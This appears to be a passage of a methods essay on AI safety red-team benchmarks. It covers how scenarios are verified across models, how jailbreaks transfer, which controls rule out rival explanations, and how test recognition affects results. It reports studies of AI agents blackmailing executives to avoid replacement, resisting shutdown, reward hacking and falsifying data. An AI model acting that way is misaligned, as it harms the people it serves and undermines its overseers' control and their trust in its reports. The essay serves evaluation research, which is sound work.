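Even with an accurate judge and a fair direct request, testing a scenario on one model only shows how that model behaves. Most people who use a benchmark will run it on other models, often newer ones. Builders therefore try candidate scenarios on several verification models, and they have to decide how many of those models a scenario must succeed on to be admitted.

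Wu and colleagues require success on one of five models, with up to five attempts on each. A stricter builder could require success on all five. If every model has the same per-attempt rate p and the attempts are independent, pass@5 on each model is s = 1 − (1 − p)^5, and the two rules admit a scenario with these probabilities:

any of five = 1 − (1 − s)^5 = 1 − (1 − p)^25

all five = s^5

| Per-attempt rate on every model | Any of five | At least three of five | All five |
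|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 0.8% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.5 | practically 100% | 99.97% | 85% |

The "any" rule accepts a scenario that succeeds at least once in 25 attempts, so it admits many scenarios that hardly ever work. The "all" rule excludes these, but it still requires only one success per model. If builders also required three successes in five attempts on each model, a scenario with a success rate of 0.5 on each model would pass on all five only 3% of the time.

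Real scenarios rarely succeed at the same rate on every model. If the hotel scenario elicits a false entry 90% of the time on one model and never on the other four, the "any" rule will almost certainly admit it and the "all" rule never will. The scenario may be an excellent test of that one model, but readers who see only "succeeded on at least one of five" can't tell that it failed on the other four.

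Testing on more models helps a builder estimate how often a scenario elicits harmful behavior across models in general. Suppose the success rate averages 0.5 across all models, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between them, and the builder has time for 25 runs. Doing all 25 on one model estimates the average with a standard error of 31 percentage points. Doing five runs on each of five models reduces the error to 16 points, and doing one run on each of 25 models reduces it to 10. These figures assume that the builder picks models whose weaknesses are unrelated.

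### Models that fail together

If five models share a weakness, success on all five is only slightly stronger evidence than success on one. When the success rates of every two models have a correlation of r, an average over n models is as precise as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) uncorrelated models. With r = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 uncorrelated ones, and the standard error in the example rises from 16 points to 25. At the same correlation, a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than two.

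*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) contains data on how often the same prompts elicit harmful responses from different models. Seven models answered 6,000 prompts, and 1,535 of the 41,944 responses were harmful. 509 prompts elicited a harmful response from at least one model, and 18 did so from all seven. If the models' failures had been independent, at least about 1,380 prompts would have elicited a harmful response from some model, and practically none would have done so from all seven.

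Part of this overlap exists because some prompts are harmless and no model fails on them. But even if all the failures fell on the 53% of prompts labeled malicious, they would have been spread over about 1,250 prompts if the models failed independently. The models are not interchangeable either, since only 3.5% of the prompts that defeated at least one model defeated them all. Another 43 prompts defeated all three models in Google's Gemma family and no others. A builder who used those three models for verification would have counted three successes for each of these prompts, even though the weakness was specific to one family.

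Models also make similar mistakes outside safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the strongest models may be the least independent. But shared errors of knowledge don't prove that models share safety failures.

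In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested on 20 open models whether attacks transfer more reliably between similar models. They collected ten responses from each model to each of 10,329 attack texts, and defined a text's strength on a model as the average harmfulness score of those ten responses. They measured similarity using only harmless prompts, by checking whether two models' internal representations placed the same prompts close together. The more similar two models were, the better a text's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. All very similar pairs shared weaknesses, as did some dissimilar pairs.

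They then changed how similar the models were by distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. Attack texts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. Models can therefore come to share weaknesses even if the training data contain nothing harmful from the teacher.

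Results on different models may not be independent, because companies train models on each other's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. Two of the five verification models for ISC-Bench are DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic is a competitor, and it doesn't show that these versions learned from Claude. If they did, a scenario's success on them may be a good predictor of its success on Claude, but it shouldn't count as two independent results.

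Choosing models from different companies is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, and size doesn't reliably predict which models fail together either. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared models by their failure rates in five categories of harm and found a correlation of 0.97 between a very small Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.33 between two models of about 70 billion parameters. With only five categories, an observed correlation of 0.9 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99, so builders would need results on many individual scenarios to learn which models fail together.

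### When a model can't do the task

A model may fail to show the target behavior because it is safe or because it can't do the task. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models completed examples of a task before asking them to attempt it. Qwen 2.5-14B produced harmful content 22% of the time without an example and 96% of the time with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already do the task, and its rate rose only from 91% to 93%.

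Most of the small model's harmless attempts were evidently not principled refusals. But the example also contained harmful content that the model could imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model understood the task or copied the example, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An example with harmless content would test understanding more cleanly.

In that experiment they sorted the results into four outcomes, which builders should count separately in any scenario. The percentages here are invented for two models in the hotel scenario:

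| Outcome | What the assistant does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completion | Finishes the report with a made-up test | 20% | 20% |
| Safe completion | Finishes the report and marks the month as missing | 70% | 5% |
| Task failure | Produces no usable report | 5% | 70% |
| Refusal | Declines to write the report on safety grounds | 5% | 5% |

Models A and B both falsify records in 20% of attempts, but among the reports they finish, model A falsifies 22% and model B falsifies 80%. If model B's successor is better at finishing reports and otherwise the same, it will falsify far more records. The 20% is still the right figure for the harm model B does today, so builders should publish the full breakdown.

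Some task failures are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues found that models, notably Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes explained how to finish the task without doing it. They suspect these models had noticed the harmful requirement and were avoiding it without openly refusing.

The "all" rule is especially vulnerable to models that can't do the task. If four verification models make the false entry 90% of the time and the fifth can't open the file, the scenario will never pass. Builders who use this rule should first test each model on harmless tasks, as Kumar and colleagues did with their browser agents.

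### How well results carry over to other models

The best evidence on whether ISC-Bench scenarios transfer across models comes from *SafeRedirect*, a paper about a defense. Pan, Wu and Yao (2026) ran three of the benchmark's 53 scenarios on seven models, with 100 harmful goals per scenario. Without any defense, the models produced harmful content in 71.2% of runs on average. Wu and colleagues had found an average of 91.5% for the same three scenarios on four models.

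Both teams counted only the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Their results for single responses, together with Wu and colleagues' results for agents that could edit files and run programs over many steps, were:

| Model | Wu and colleagues, single response | Pan and colleagues, single response | Wu and colleagues, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 82.7% | 91.7% |
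| Grok 4.1 (Pan and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast) | 96.7% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | not tested | 77.3% |

The choice of models explains only part of the 20-point gap. Pan and colleagues also tested GLM-5 (50%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (65%), MiniMax M2.7 (69%) and Kimi K2.5 (82%), which lowered their average from 77% to 71%. On the three models that the two studies roughly share, the other study's average was 91% and theirs was 77%, so about 13 points of the gap come from something else.

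Much of that remainder comes from GPT-5.2 on a single scenario, which succeeded 20% of the time, while the other two succeeded 80% and 76%. The judges also differed, with GPT-4o scoring the original runs and Grok 4.1 the later ones. Pan and colleagues counted a run as unsafe only if their software extracted the harmful content from the response, so failed extractions lowered their rates. They may also have used different versions of the tasks or models. We can't tell how much each difference contributed without rescoring the same responses with both methods.

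An earlier version of Wu and colleagues' paper reported a higher figure, 95.3%, which isn't comparable with a plain average of 71.2% because it averages each model's worst result across scenarios and types of run. Using it would make the gap look even larger.

Despite the gap, the three scenarios transferred well. Each had a success rate of at least 20% on every one of the seven models. Kimi K2.5, the only one of the seven used for verification, had a rate of 82%, compared with an average of 69% for the other six. Two of those six had higher rates than Kimi, so the scenarios' success clearly doesn't depend on the models used to verify them. But Wu and colleagues chose these three as representative examples, and they haven't measured severity the same way for the other 50.

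They do report that every model they tested produced harmful content under at least one configuration, and their public collection covers 62 models. This shows that the problem is widespread, but it is weak evidence about any one scenario, because a model that rarely fails in any given scenario can still easily fail in at least one of 53.

The type of run can also change which model looks safer. Grok 4.1 was 9 percentage points less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in single responses but 17 points safer in multi-step runs. A builder who verifies a scenario with single responses therefore has to verify it again in multi-step runs before using it to rank agents. The failure rates alone don't show whether Grok refused more often over many steps or failed to finish more tasks, and only a count of the four outcomes would.

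### Finding each model's own boundary

Any fixed threshold, whether it requires success on one model or five, will admit scenarios that are too easy or too hard for some later model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose choosing tests separately for each model. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for prompts on which the model behaves safely about half the time.

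It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's resistance and β is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability q of a safe response is 50%. One attempt gives q(1 − q) units of information about θ, which is 0.25 at q = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. One attempt at a prompt with q = 0.5 therefore gives almost as much information as three attempts at a prompt that the model handles safely 90% of the time, and about as much as 25 attempts at one that it handles safely 99% of the time.

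Wang and colleagues first ran each prompt 40 times on each of nine reference models. They kept a prompt if at least one model responded safely between 20% and 80% of the time, then estimated the difficulty of each. To place a new model on the scale, they pick prompts whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of the model's resistance. If the model falls outside the range of the nine, a search program creates new prompts near its boundary, and the reference models answer these too so that the new prompts can be placed on the same scale.

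Like the "any" rule, this admission rule requires success on only one model, but it is much stricter because it sets a minimum measured rate. A prompt that elicits harm 2% of the time on all nine models has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 20% on any of them in 40 attempts per model. Accepting a single success therefore does much more to make the "any" rule lax than accepting a single model does.

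When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time, the order of difficulty of the harmful requests hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.992). But three of five new models were more resistant to harmful requests than any of the nine reference models. The most resistant new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 3.60, while the highest score among the reference models was 1.05. On a prompt that the most resistant reference model handles safely half the time, the formula predicts that Falcon will be safe 93% of the time. A builder who verifies scenarios on a fixed set of models could easily find that they rarely work on a new one.

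With nine models and 40 attempts on each, the method takes 360 runs per prompt, or 19,080 for a benchmark of 53 scenarios, which would be expensive for long agent tasks. The formula also assumes that the same prompts are difficult for all models, but only Gemma models failed on 43 prompts. On harmful-request prompts created near each model's boundary, the predicted rates were typically off by 16 to 34 percentage points, when chance alone would produce an error of about 8.

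The filter also removes any prompt on which all nine models fail every time. Such a prompt can't help rank these models, but developers badly need to know about it. Boundary scenarios are therefore best for comparing models, and builders should list the universal failures separately. If builders scored scenarios only as safe or unsafe, a model that couldn't do the task would appear resistant.

### When to check scenarios again

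Newer models are not always safer, so builders can't assume that old scenarios will gradually stop working. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses in 35.5% of its tests, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Candidate scenarios that failed because the verification models couldn't do the task may also work on more capable models.

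A scenario can stop eliciting harmful behavior even if the model does not change. As a defense, Pan and colleagues tested a short standing instruction that permits the model to leave the task unfinished. It reduced the average rate from 71.2% to 8.0%, and to zero for GPT-5.2. A company could quickly add such an instruction to its product without changing the model's name. The effect may also depend on the type of run. With a general safety reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 23% of Wu and colleagues' single-response runs but in 92% of their multi-step runs.

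Rechecking on a fixed schedule therefore makes less sense than rechecking whenever builders add a model to the results or the model version, standing instructions, tools or judge change. Developers release new models every few months, so this means several checks a year.

A check can take few runs. Suppose a scenario had a success rate of 0.9, and the builder reruns it ten times and investigates if it succeeds six times or fewer. This rule gives a false alarm 1.3% of the time and catches a fall to 0.5 about 83% of the time. Checking 53 scenarios this way takes 530 runs per model, with fewer than one false alarm expected.

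If a scenario elicits harmful behavior less often on a new model, the builder should also rerun it on an old one. If the old model still misbehaves as often as before, the scenario is intact and the new model responds to it differently. If the old model's rate has fallen too, a tool, file or judge has probably changed. Companies withdraw old models from their services, so builders need at least one verification model that they can store and run themselves.

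### Data that would settle the choice of threshold

Builders could compare the "any" and "all" rules fairly only if they kept running the candidates that each rule rejects. A benchmark that publishes only its admitted scenarios can't show how many good or bad ones a stricter rule would have rejected.

A suitable experiment might run 100 candidate scenarios 20 times each on ten models, or 20,000 runs in total. Researchers would apply each admission rule to the first five attempts on five of the models, then compare how often the admitted scenarios elicit harmful behavior on the other five. They would repeat this with different splits, including some that keep all of a company's models on the same side, and with models released later. They would also need to test direct requests on every model and count the four outcomes. Otherwise, a rule could look good because it selects scenarios that any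 model will comply with, or look bad because some models can't do the tasks.

Angell and colleagues collected ten responses from each of 20 models to every attack text, so their data are already in nearly the right form. Anyone with access to the data could apply the rules to five models and count successes on the other 15. The result would apply only to single messages and older open models, so builders of agent scenarios would still need to run their own experiment. They would also have to decide what the threshold is for, since selecting scenarios that work on every model will discard many of those that best distinguish between models.

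## What other controls can rule out, and what they leave open

A large gap between the rates of harmful behavior under the scenario and the direct request shows only that something in the scenario matters, even if the scenario works on many models. The hotel scenario is longer than the direct request, comes as files instead of a chat message, gives the model tools, has a respectable purpose and never mentions a false entry. Any of these differences could cause the gap, and a developer needs to know which before trying to fix the problem.

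Testing every combination of five features takes 2^5 = 32 versions of the scenario, or 640 runs per model at 20 runs per version. Removing one feature at a time takes only five extra versions, but the results can mislead. If the files and the respectable purpose are each enough to elicit the false entry, removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the model makes the false entry only when both are present, removing either one stops it, so each seems to explain the whole effect.

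### When the harmful content has no place in the task

Wu and colleagues tested how much it matters that the harmful content fits the task. In the genuine setting, the task was to test a safety classifier, a program that detects harmful text, so it needed harmful examples. They compared this with a made-up task and with a real but unrelated one that had no reason to need such text. The models produced harmful content at these rates:

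| Setting | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine task | 97% | 98% |
| Made-up task | 43% | 94% |
| Unrelated task | 23% | 73% |

These rates include harm scores of 4, so they aren't comparable with the main ISC-Bench results.

Replacing the genuine task with the unrelated one lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 74 points but DeepSeek's by only 25, so the task explains much less of DeepSeek's behavior. DeepSeek is also a verification model, and a scenario needs to succeed on only one such model to enter the benchmark. A scenario could therefore qualify on DeepSeek alone, even though DeepSeek would often have written the harmful text in the same format without a sensible reason. Checking that DeepSeek refuses the direct request doesn't prevent this, because the direct request lacks both the task and the format.

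The middle row is harder to interpret because the two models got different made-up tasks, so the gap between 43% and 94% may come from the tasks instead of the models. GPT-5.2's task also relied on software that doesn't exist, so confusion may explain some of its lower rate.

Wu and colleagues also described the genuine task to GPT-5.2 and asked for the same data, but left out the files and error messages. The model refused 74 of 100 requests, so the purpose without the files elicited harmful content at most 26% of the time. The files without a fitting purpose elicited it 23% of the time, and the two together elicited it 97% of the time. The comparison is rough because one test counted refusals and the other used harm scores, but it suggests that GPT-5.2's behavior depends on the combination, and that testing either feature alone would have missed most of the effect.

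### Harm to people and harm to furniture

A model that behaves safely in a scenario may be responding to the harm, or it may avoid any option with an obvious drawback. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) includes a control set to separate these explanations. In the benchmark, the model acts as a manager with two options. One meets a business target but harms people, and the other is safe but misses the target. In the control set, the first option harms only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage.

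The main set has 1,428 scenarios and the control set 1,012. The models chose the option that met the target at these rates:

| Model | Objects harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 44% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 4% |

The last column may include a few runs with no clear choice, which Simhi and colleagues counted as failures.

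Claude Sonnet 4 has the safest result in the last column, but it also rarely met the target in the control set, where only furniture was at stake. Putting people at risk lowered its rate by just 9 points. GPT-4o harmed people far more often, but its difference between the two conditions was 41 points. Without the control set, we would have attributed all of Sonnet's safe choices to concern for people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the benchmark's design is now more interesting than the ranking.

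Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the models chose harmful options because they failed to recognize the harm. They asked each model which of the two options was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant the option that met the target was more harmful and 4 was neutral. On the main set, people's ratings averaged 2.1 and the models' averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. On the control set, people averaged 4.0 and the models 3.6 to 5.2. The models could evidently tell which option was worse when asked, so a failure to recognize harm is unlikely to explain their choices.

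The control set doesn't rule out other explanations. Every scenario combines several pressures: the harm is small and hard to trace, missing the target may end the system's use, and competitors already take the harmful option. Because of the cost, Simhi and colleagues didn't remove these pressures one at a time. They did test adding one, an instruction to put the goal above everything else. It reduced Gemini's rate of avoiding harm to people from 56% to under 1%, but Sonnet's only from 96% to 90%. Human raters also found the control scenarios somewhat less realistic than the others (3.4 against 4.0 out of 5), which could explain some of the difference between the sets.

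### Orders, incentives and threats

A model that cheats to get a result its manager demanded may just be following orders. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two versions of each of its 40 scenarios. In every scenario, an agent has a performance target that it can't reach honestly. The "mandated" version orders the agent to reach the target, while the "incentivized" version only describes the target and why it matters. The files, tools and rules are the same in both versions.

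A revised edition of the paper covers 12 models from 2025 and 2026, with one run of each version at temperature 0. In the 473 pairs where both runs worked, the agents broke the rules 34% of the time under orders and 29% of the time with only an incentive. They broke the rules in both versions in 109 pairs, only under orders in 50, and only with an incentive in 30. If orders made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though every model was given the same 40 scenarios. Orders therefore seem to increase violations a little, but obedience can't explain most of them.

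Li and colleagues call the 30 incentive-only cases "proactive deception" and suggest several mechanisms, such as explicit orders triggering the models' refusal training. Each version was run only once, so some of these cases may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 had four violations only with an incentive and one only under orders. If the two versions were equally likely to elicit a violation, a split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time.

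The comparison also can't show that the target caused the violations, because both versions contain it. An agent might falsify data through carelessness, or because it treats any failed check as an error to correct. To test these explanations, builders would need a third version with the same files and no target.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* included control versions of its best-known scenario, in which a model facing replacement can blackmail an executive to prevent it. These versions removed either the conflict between the model's goal and the company's or the threat to the model. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, reports that some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement shared their goals, so a goal conflict wasn't necessary. Hryszko also reports that in a later study by Gomez, two models used sensitive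 information coercively with neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat.

Gomez also gave the models an official channel for raising concerns, and the blackmail rate across ten models fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. This control addresses a frequent criticism of the original scenario, that it closed off other ways to reach the goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that the scenario's designers acknowledged this. The result suggests that much of the blackmail depended on the lack of a legitimate alternative, and removing the threat from the scenario could not have shown that.

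Removing a threat usually changes a scenario's tone too, and tone alone can have a large effect. Hryszko ran 3,000 trials of the blackmail scenario on four models, keeping the goals and constraints the same and changing only how the standing instructions described the model's relationship with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercive outputs fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models produced too few coercive outputs to show whether the change affected them. Hryszko attributes the result to training that rewards models for both serving and suspecting users, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and friendlier instructions may work for simpler reasons.

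Ambiguous instructions are another possible explanation for harmful behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown in one test environment when the instructions clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found, in over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, that resistance to shutdown depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

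### Isolating one sentence

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes the most thorough use of controls. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, writing down the sample sizes, comparisons and main outcomes before each one began. Preregistration prevents a researcher from running many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

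Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% of members cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to see. Of the agents who later saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. These results, especially the first-round rate, suggest that teamwork makes agents more likely to cheat, but they don't establish it.

Vaid traced the first-round difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Being on a team had no visible effect of its own, but comparing only lone agents with teams would have made it look like the cause.

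Other experiments changed only the cheat's label. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of agents cheated after seeing them.

The accepted cheat may still act as permission, or it may just show a method that works, since every honest solution fails the faulty test. The effect of changing the labels supports the first explanation, because the code was the same each time. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Vaid's data include a rough test of each by itself. A working cheat with no author or label raised lone agents' cheating from 4 to 12 of 60, and the sentence about acceptance, without a cheat to copy, produced the 30 of 68. These rates, 20% and 44%, are far below 94%, so permission and a working example probably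 reinforce each other. But the results come from separate experiments, and the sentence about acceptance also tells agents how the grading works, so it doesn't test permission alone.

Vaid took two further precautions that builders could copy. In a team-chat experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater posted a message endorsing the cheat, compared with 54 without it, while an honest warning reduced the number to 18. Because the endorsement had almost no effect, an extra message alone doesn't explain the fall. The models that confirmed suspected cheats also weren't shown which condition each submission came from, so the expected result couldn't bias their judgments.

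The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it understood the problem, and inability doesn't explain why it didn't cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and other kinds of harm may spread differently or not at all.

### Harmless twins in the same words

In the hotel scenario, a model may invent the fire-alarm test because it disregards safety, or because it fills in any blank it finds. Builders can distinguish these explanations with a second scenario that copies the first almost word for word but has nothing serious at stake. Its task might be to write a yearly report on the lobby flowers, with the record of one monthly delivery missing.

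Suppose the model invents the fire-alarm test in 40% of attempts. If it invents the flower delivery equally often, the stakes make no difference, and the developer should look for a general habit of making up data. If it invents the delivery 95% of the time, the model has the same habit, but higher stakes reduce it. If it almost never invents the delivery, something about the safety report must be prompting the false entry, perhaps the pressure of an inspection. The fire-alarm result alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is 40% in all three.

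Another control version of the scenario keeps the fire alarm but puts the missing record in another folder, so the model can finish the report honestly. This version shows whether the model looks for the record before inventing one, and whether it can do the task.

*Lessons from a Chimp* recommends this approach for research on scheming. Many alarming studies give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. The paper suggests setting up the same conflict with desserts, by telling a model to recommend one and then telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent, the original result may show only how models handle contradictory instructions.

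Twins have to match closely because small differences between scenarios can have a large effect on what models do. Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios both ask an agent to check whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and to write a report. The models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Li and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the institutional setting. That may be right, but the two scenarios aren't exact twins, and one may have offered an easier way to cheat. Copying one scenario and changing only the destination of the report would help show whether the setting explains the difference.

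Researchers also use matched pairs to study what happens inside models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 42 pairs of requests to study refusals in OLMo-3, an open model. Copying parts of the model's internal state from one request in a pair to the other showed that refusals depended mainly on a single signal of harm, and much less on the wider information the model used in moral judgments. The pattern differed in a Llama model, so it may not be general.

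A control rules out a rival explanation only if it gives a particular result:

| Control and result | Rival explanation removed | Explanation left |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request: the rate falls | The model does this for anyone who asks | Length, format, tools, purpose or wording, alone or together |
| Unrelated task in the same format: the rate falls | The format is enough by itself | The model is wary of odd tasks, or the task has less need for harmful content |
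| Objects harmed instead of people: the model takes the harmful option far more often | General caution accounts for its safe choices | The two sets differ in realism |
| Incentive instead of an order: the rate stays high | The model is only obeying | The model would break the rules without any target |
| No goal conflict or no threat: the rate stays high | The behavior requires that pressure | Tone, another pressure or the lack of an honest alternative |
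| Clear priority between instructions: the rate stays high | The instructions were ambiguous | The model favors finishing the task over the stated priority |
| Same example with a different label: the rate changes | The example's content explains all the copying | Permission and method both contribute |
| Harmless twin in the same words: the rate is far lower | The model fills any blank it finds | Something else changed along with the stakes |

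### When the harmful output has a legitimate use

Controls can show why a model produced a piece of text, but not whether it was wrong to do so. People who test safety classifiers, for example, need harmful examples. Wu and colleagues trained one such classifier on text that models had produced in their scenarios, and its score for detecting hateful language rose from 0.45 to 0.83 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. A judge that reads only the text will label such text unsafe, even though a safety team may have good reason to want it.

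This complicates the comparison of genuine and unrelated tasks. GPT-5.2's fall from 97% on the genuine task to 23% on the unrelated one looks like a weakness if the output is always harmful, because a plausible task overcame the model's refusals. It looks more like good judgment if a legitimate purpose can justify the output. DeepSeek's 73% on the unrelated task is harder to defend, since the harmful text had no use there. By this reasoning, DeepSeek may be the less safe model even though the scenario affects it less.

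Wu and colleagues accept that the boundary between harm and acceptable dual use (work that can serve good or bad ends) depends on context. Builders can avoid part of this problem by choosing target behaviors that would be wrong even if the scenario's stated purpose were genuine. For example, a false fire-alarm record endangers guests whatever the manager intended, and detailed help with a dangerous substance can do damage once it leaves the laboratory that asked for it. An insulting sentence in a classifier's private test file is much less clearly wrong. Specialists may need to judge scenarios involving scientific data one at a time.

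### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if something in the scenario suggests that it is a test. Hryszko recounts that in the *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, models resorted to blackmail more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. Simhi and colleagues also found responses that suggested the model had recognized a test. If recognizing a test makes models more careful, the measured rate of harmful behavior will be too low.

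Test recognition can also create a false contrast between a scenario and its control. Suppose a model never falsifies the record when it recognizes a test, and otherwise does so half the time in both the hotel scenario and the direct request. If it recognizes 10% of the scenario runs and 60% of the direct requests as tests, the measured rates will be 45% and 20%. The scenario then appears to raise the rate by 25 percentage points, but only because the model recognizes it as a test less often.

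The evidence on whether models recognize tests is weak, however. *Lessons from a Chimp* discusses a study in which models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, but objects that this doesn't show a model knows when it is being tested itself. Comparing runs by what the model wrote is also unreliable, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of behavior, as Vaid notes. Details that lead a model to mention a test may also make it cautious for another reason.

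Builders could get better evidence by varying the signs that a scenario is a test. They could run the hotel scenario with obviously invented names and round numbers, then with realistic ones, keeping the missing month and the pressure the same. If the rate of harmful behavior hardly changed, the model was probably not responding to those particular signs. It might still notice others, so this control would not remove all doubt.

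### Why the rates don't give real-world frequency

Builders choose scenarios that elicit harmful behavior, so a benchmark's average rate is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues say they selected their scenarios to bring out the failure and can't estimate how common it is.

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in use, builders need to know how often situations like the scenario occur and how often the model misbehaves in them. Red-team tests measure only the second. Suppose the hotel assistant falsifies the record 40% of the time when a month is missing. If a month is missing in one job out of 100, a million jobs will produce about 4,000 false records. If a month is missing in one job out of 100,000, they will produce about four. Builders can't find out how often a month is missing by running more attempts or adding control conditions.

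Critics conclude that contrived scenarios reveal little about what models tend to do. Part of the builders' reply is that frequency matters less when the danger is deliberate misuse. ISC-Bench is openly adversarial, and someone who wants harmful content can construct the unusual situation instead of waiting for it to arise. This is a good answer for scenarios that represent attacks, but not for the hotel scenario, where nobody wants the false record and the harm depends on how often months go missing.

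Li and colleagues give a more modest reply. They use their benchmark to compare models on the same scenarios, check whether a new version has become worse, and measure how the effects of orders and incentives differ. They rule out using it to estimate how often incidents occur in deployment or to certify a model as safe. Simhi and colleagues similarly defend their two-option format as a way to force a clear priority, but accept that it prevents a model from suggesting a better option.

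These replies are reasonable as long as the scenarios are relevant to real work, and builders can check that. A company that runs the hotel assistant could sample 10,000 past jobs and count those with a missing month. If it found 20, it could run the model on copies of those jobs instead of the invented scenario. If the model produced false records in 40% of those runs, that would imply about 800 false records per million jobs. The estimate would be rough with only 20 jobs, but it would be based on situations that hotels had actually faced.
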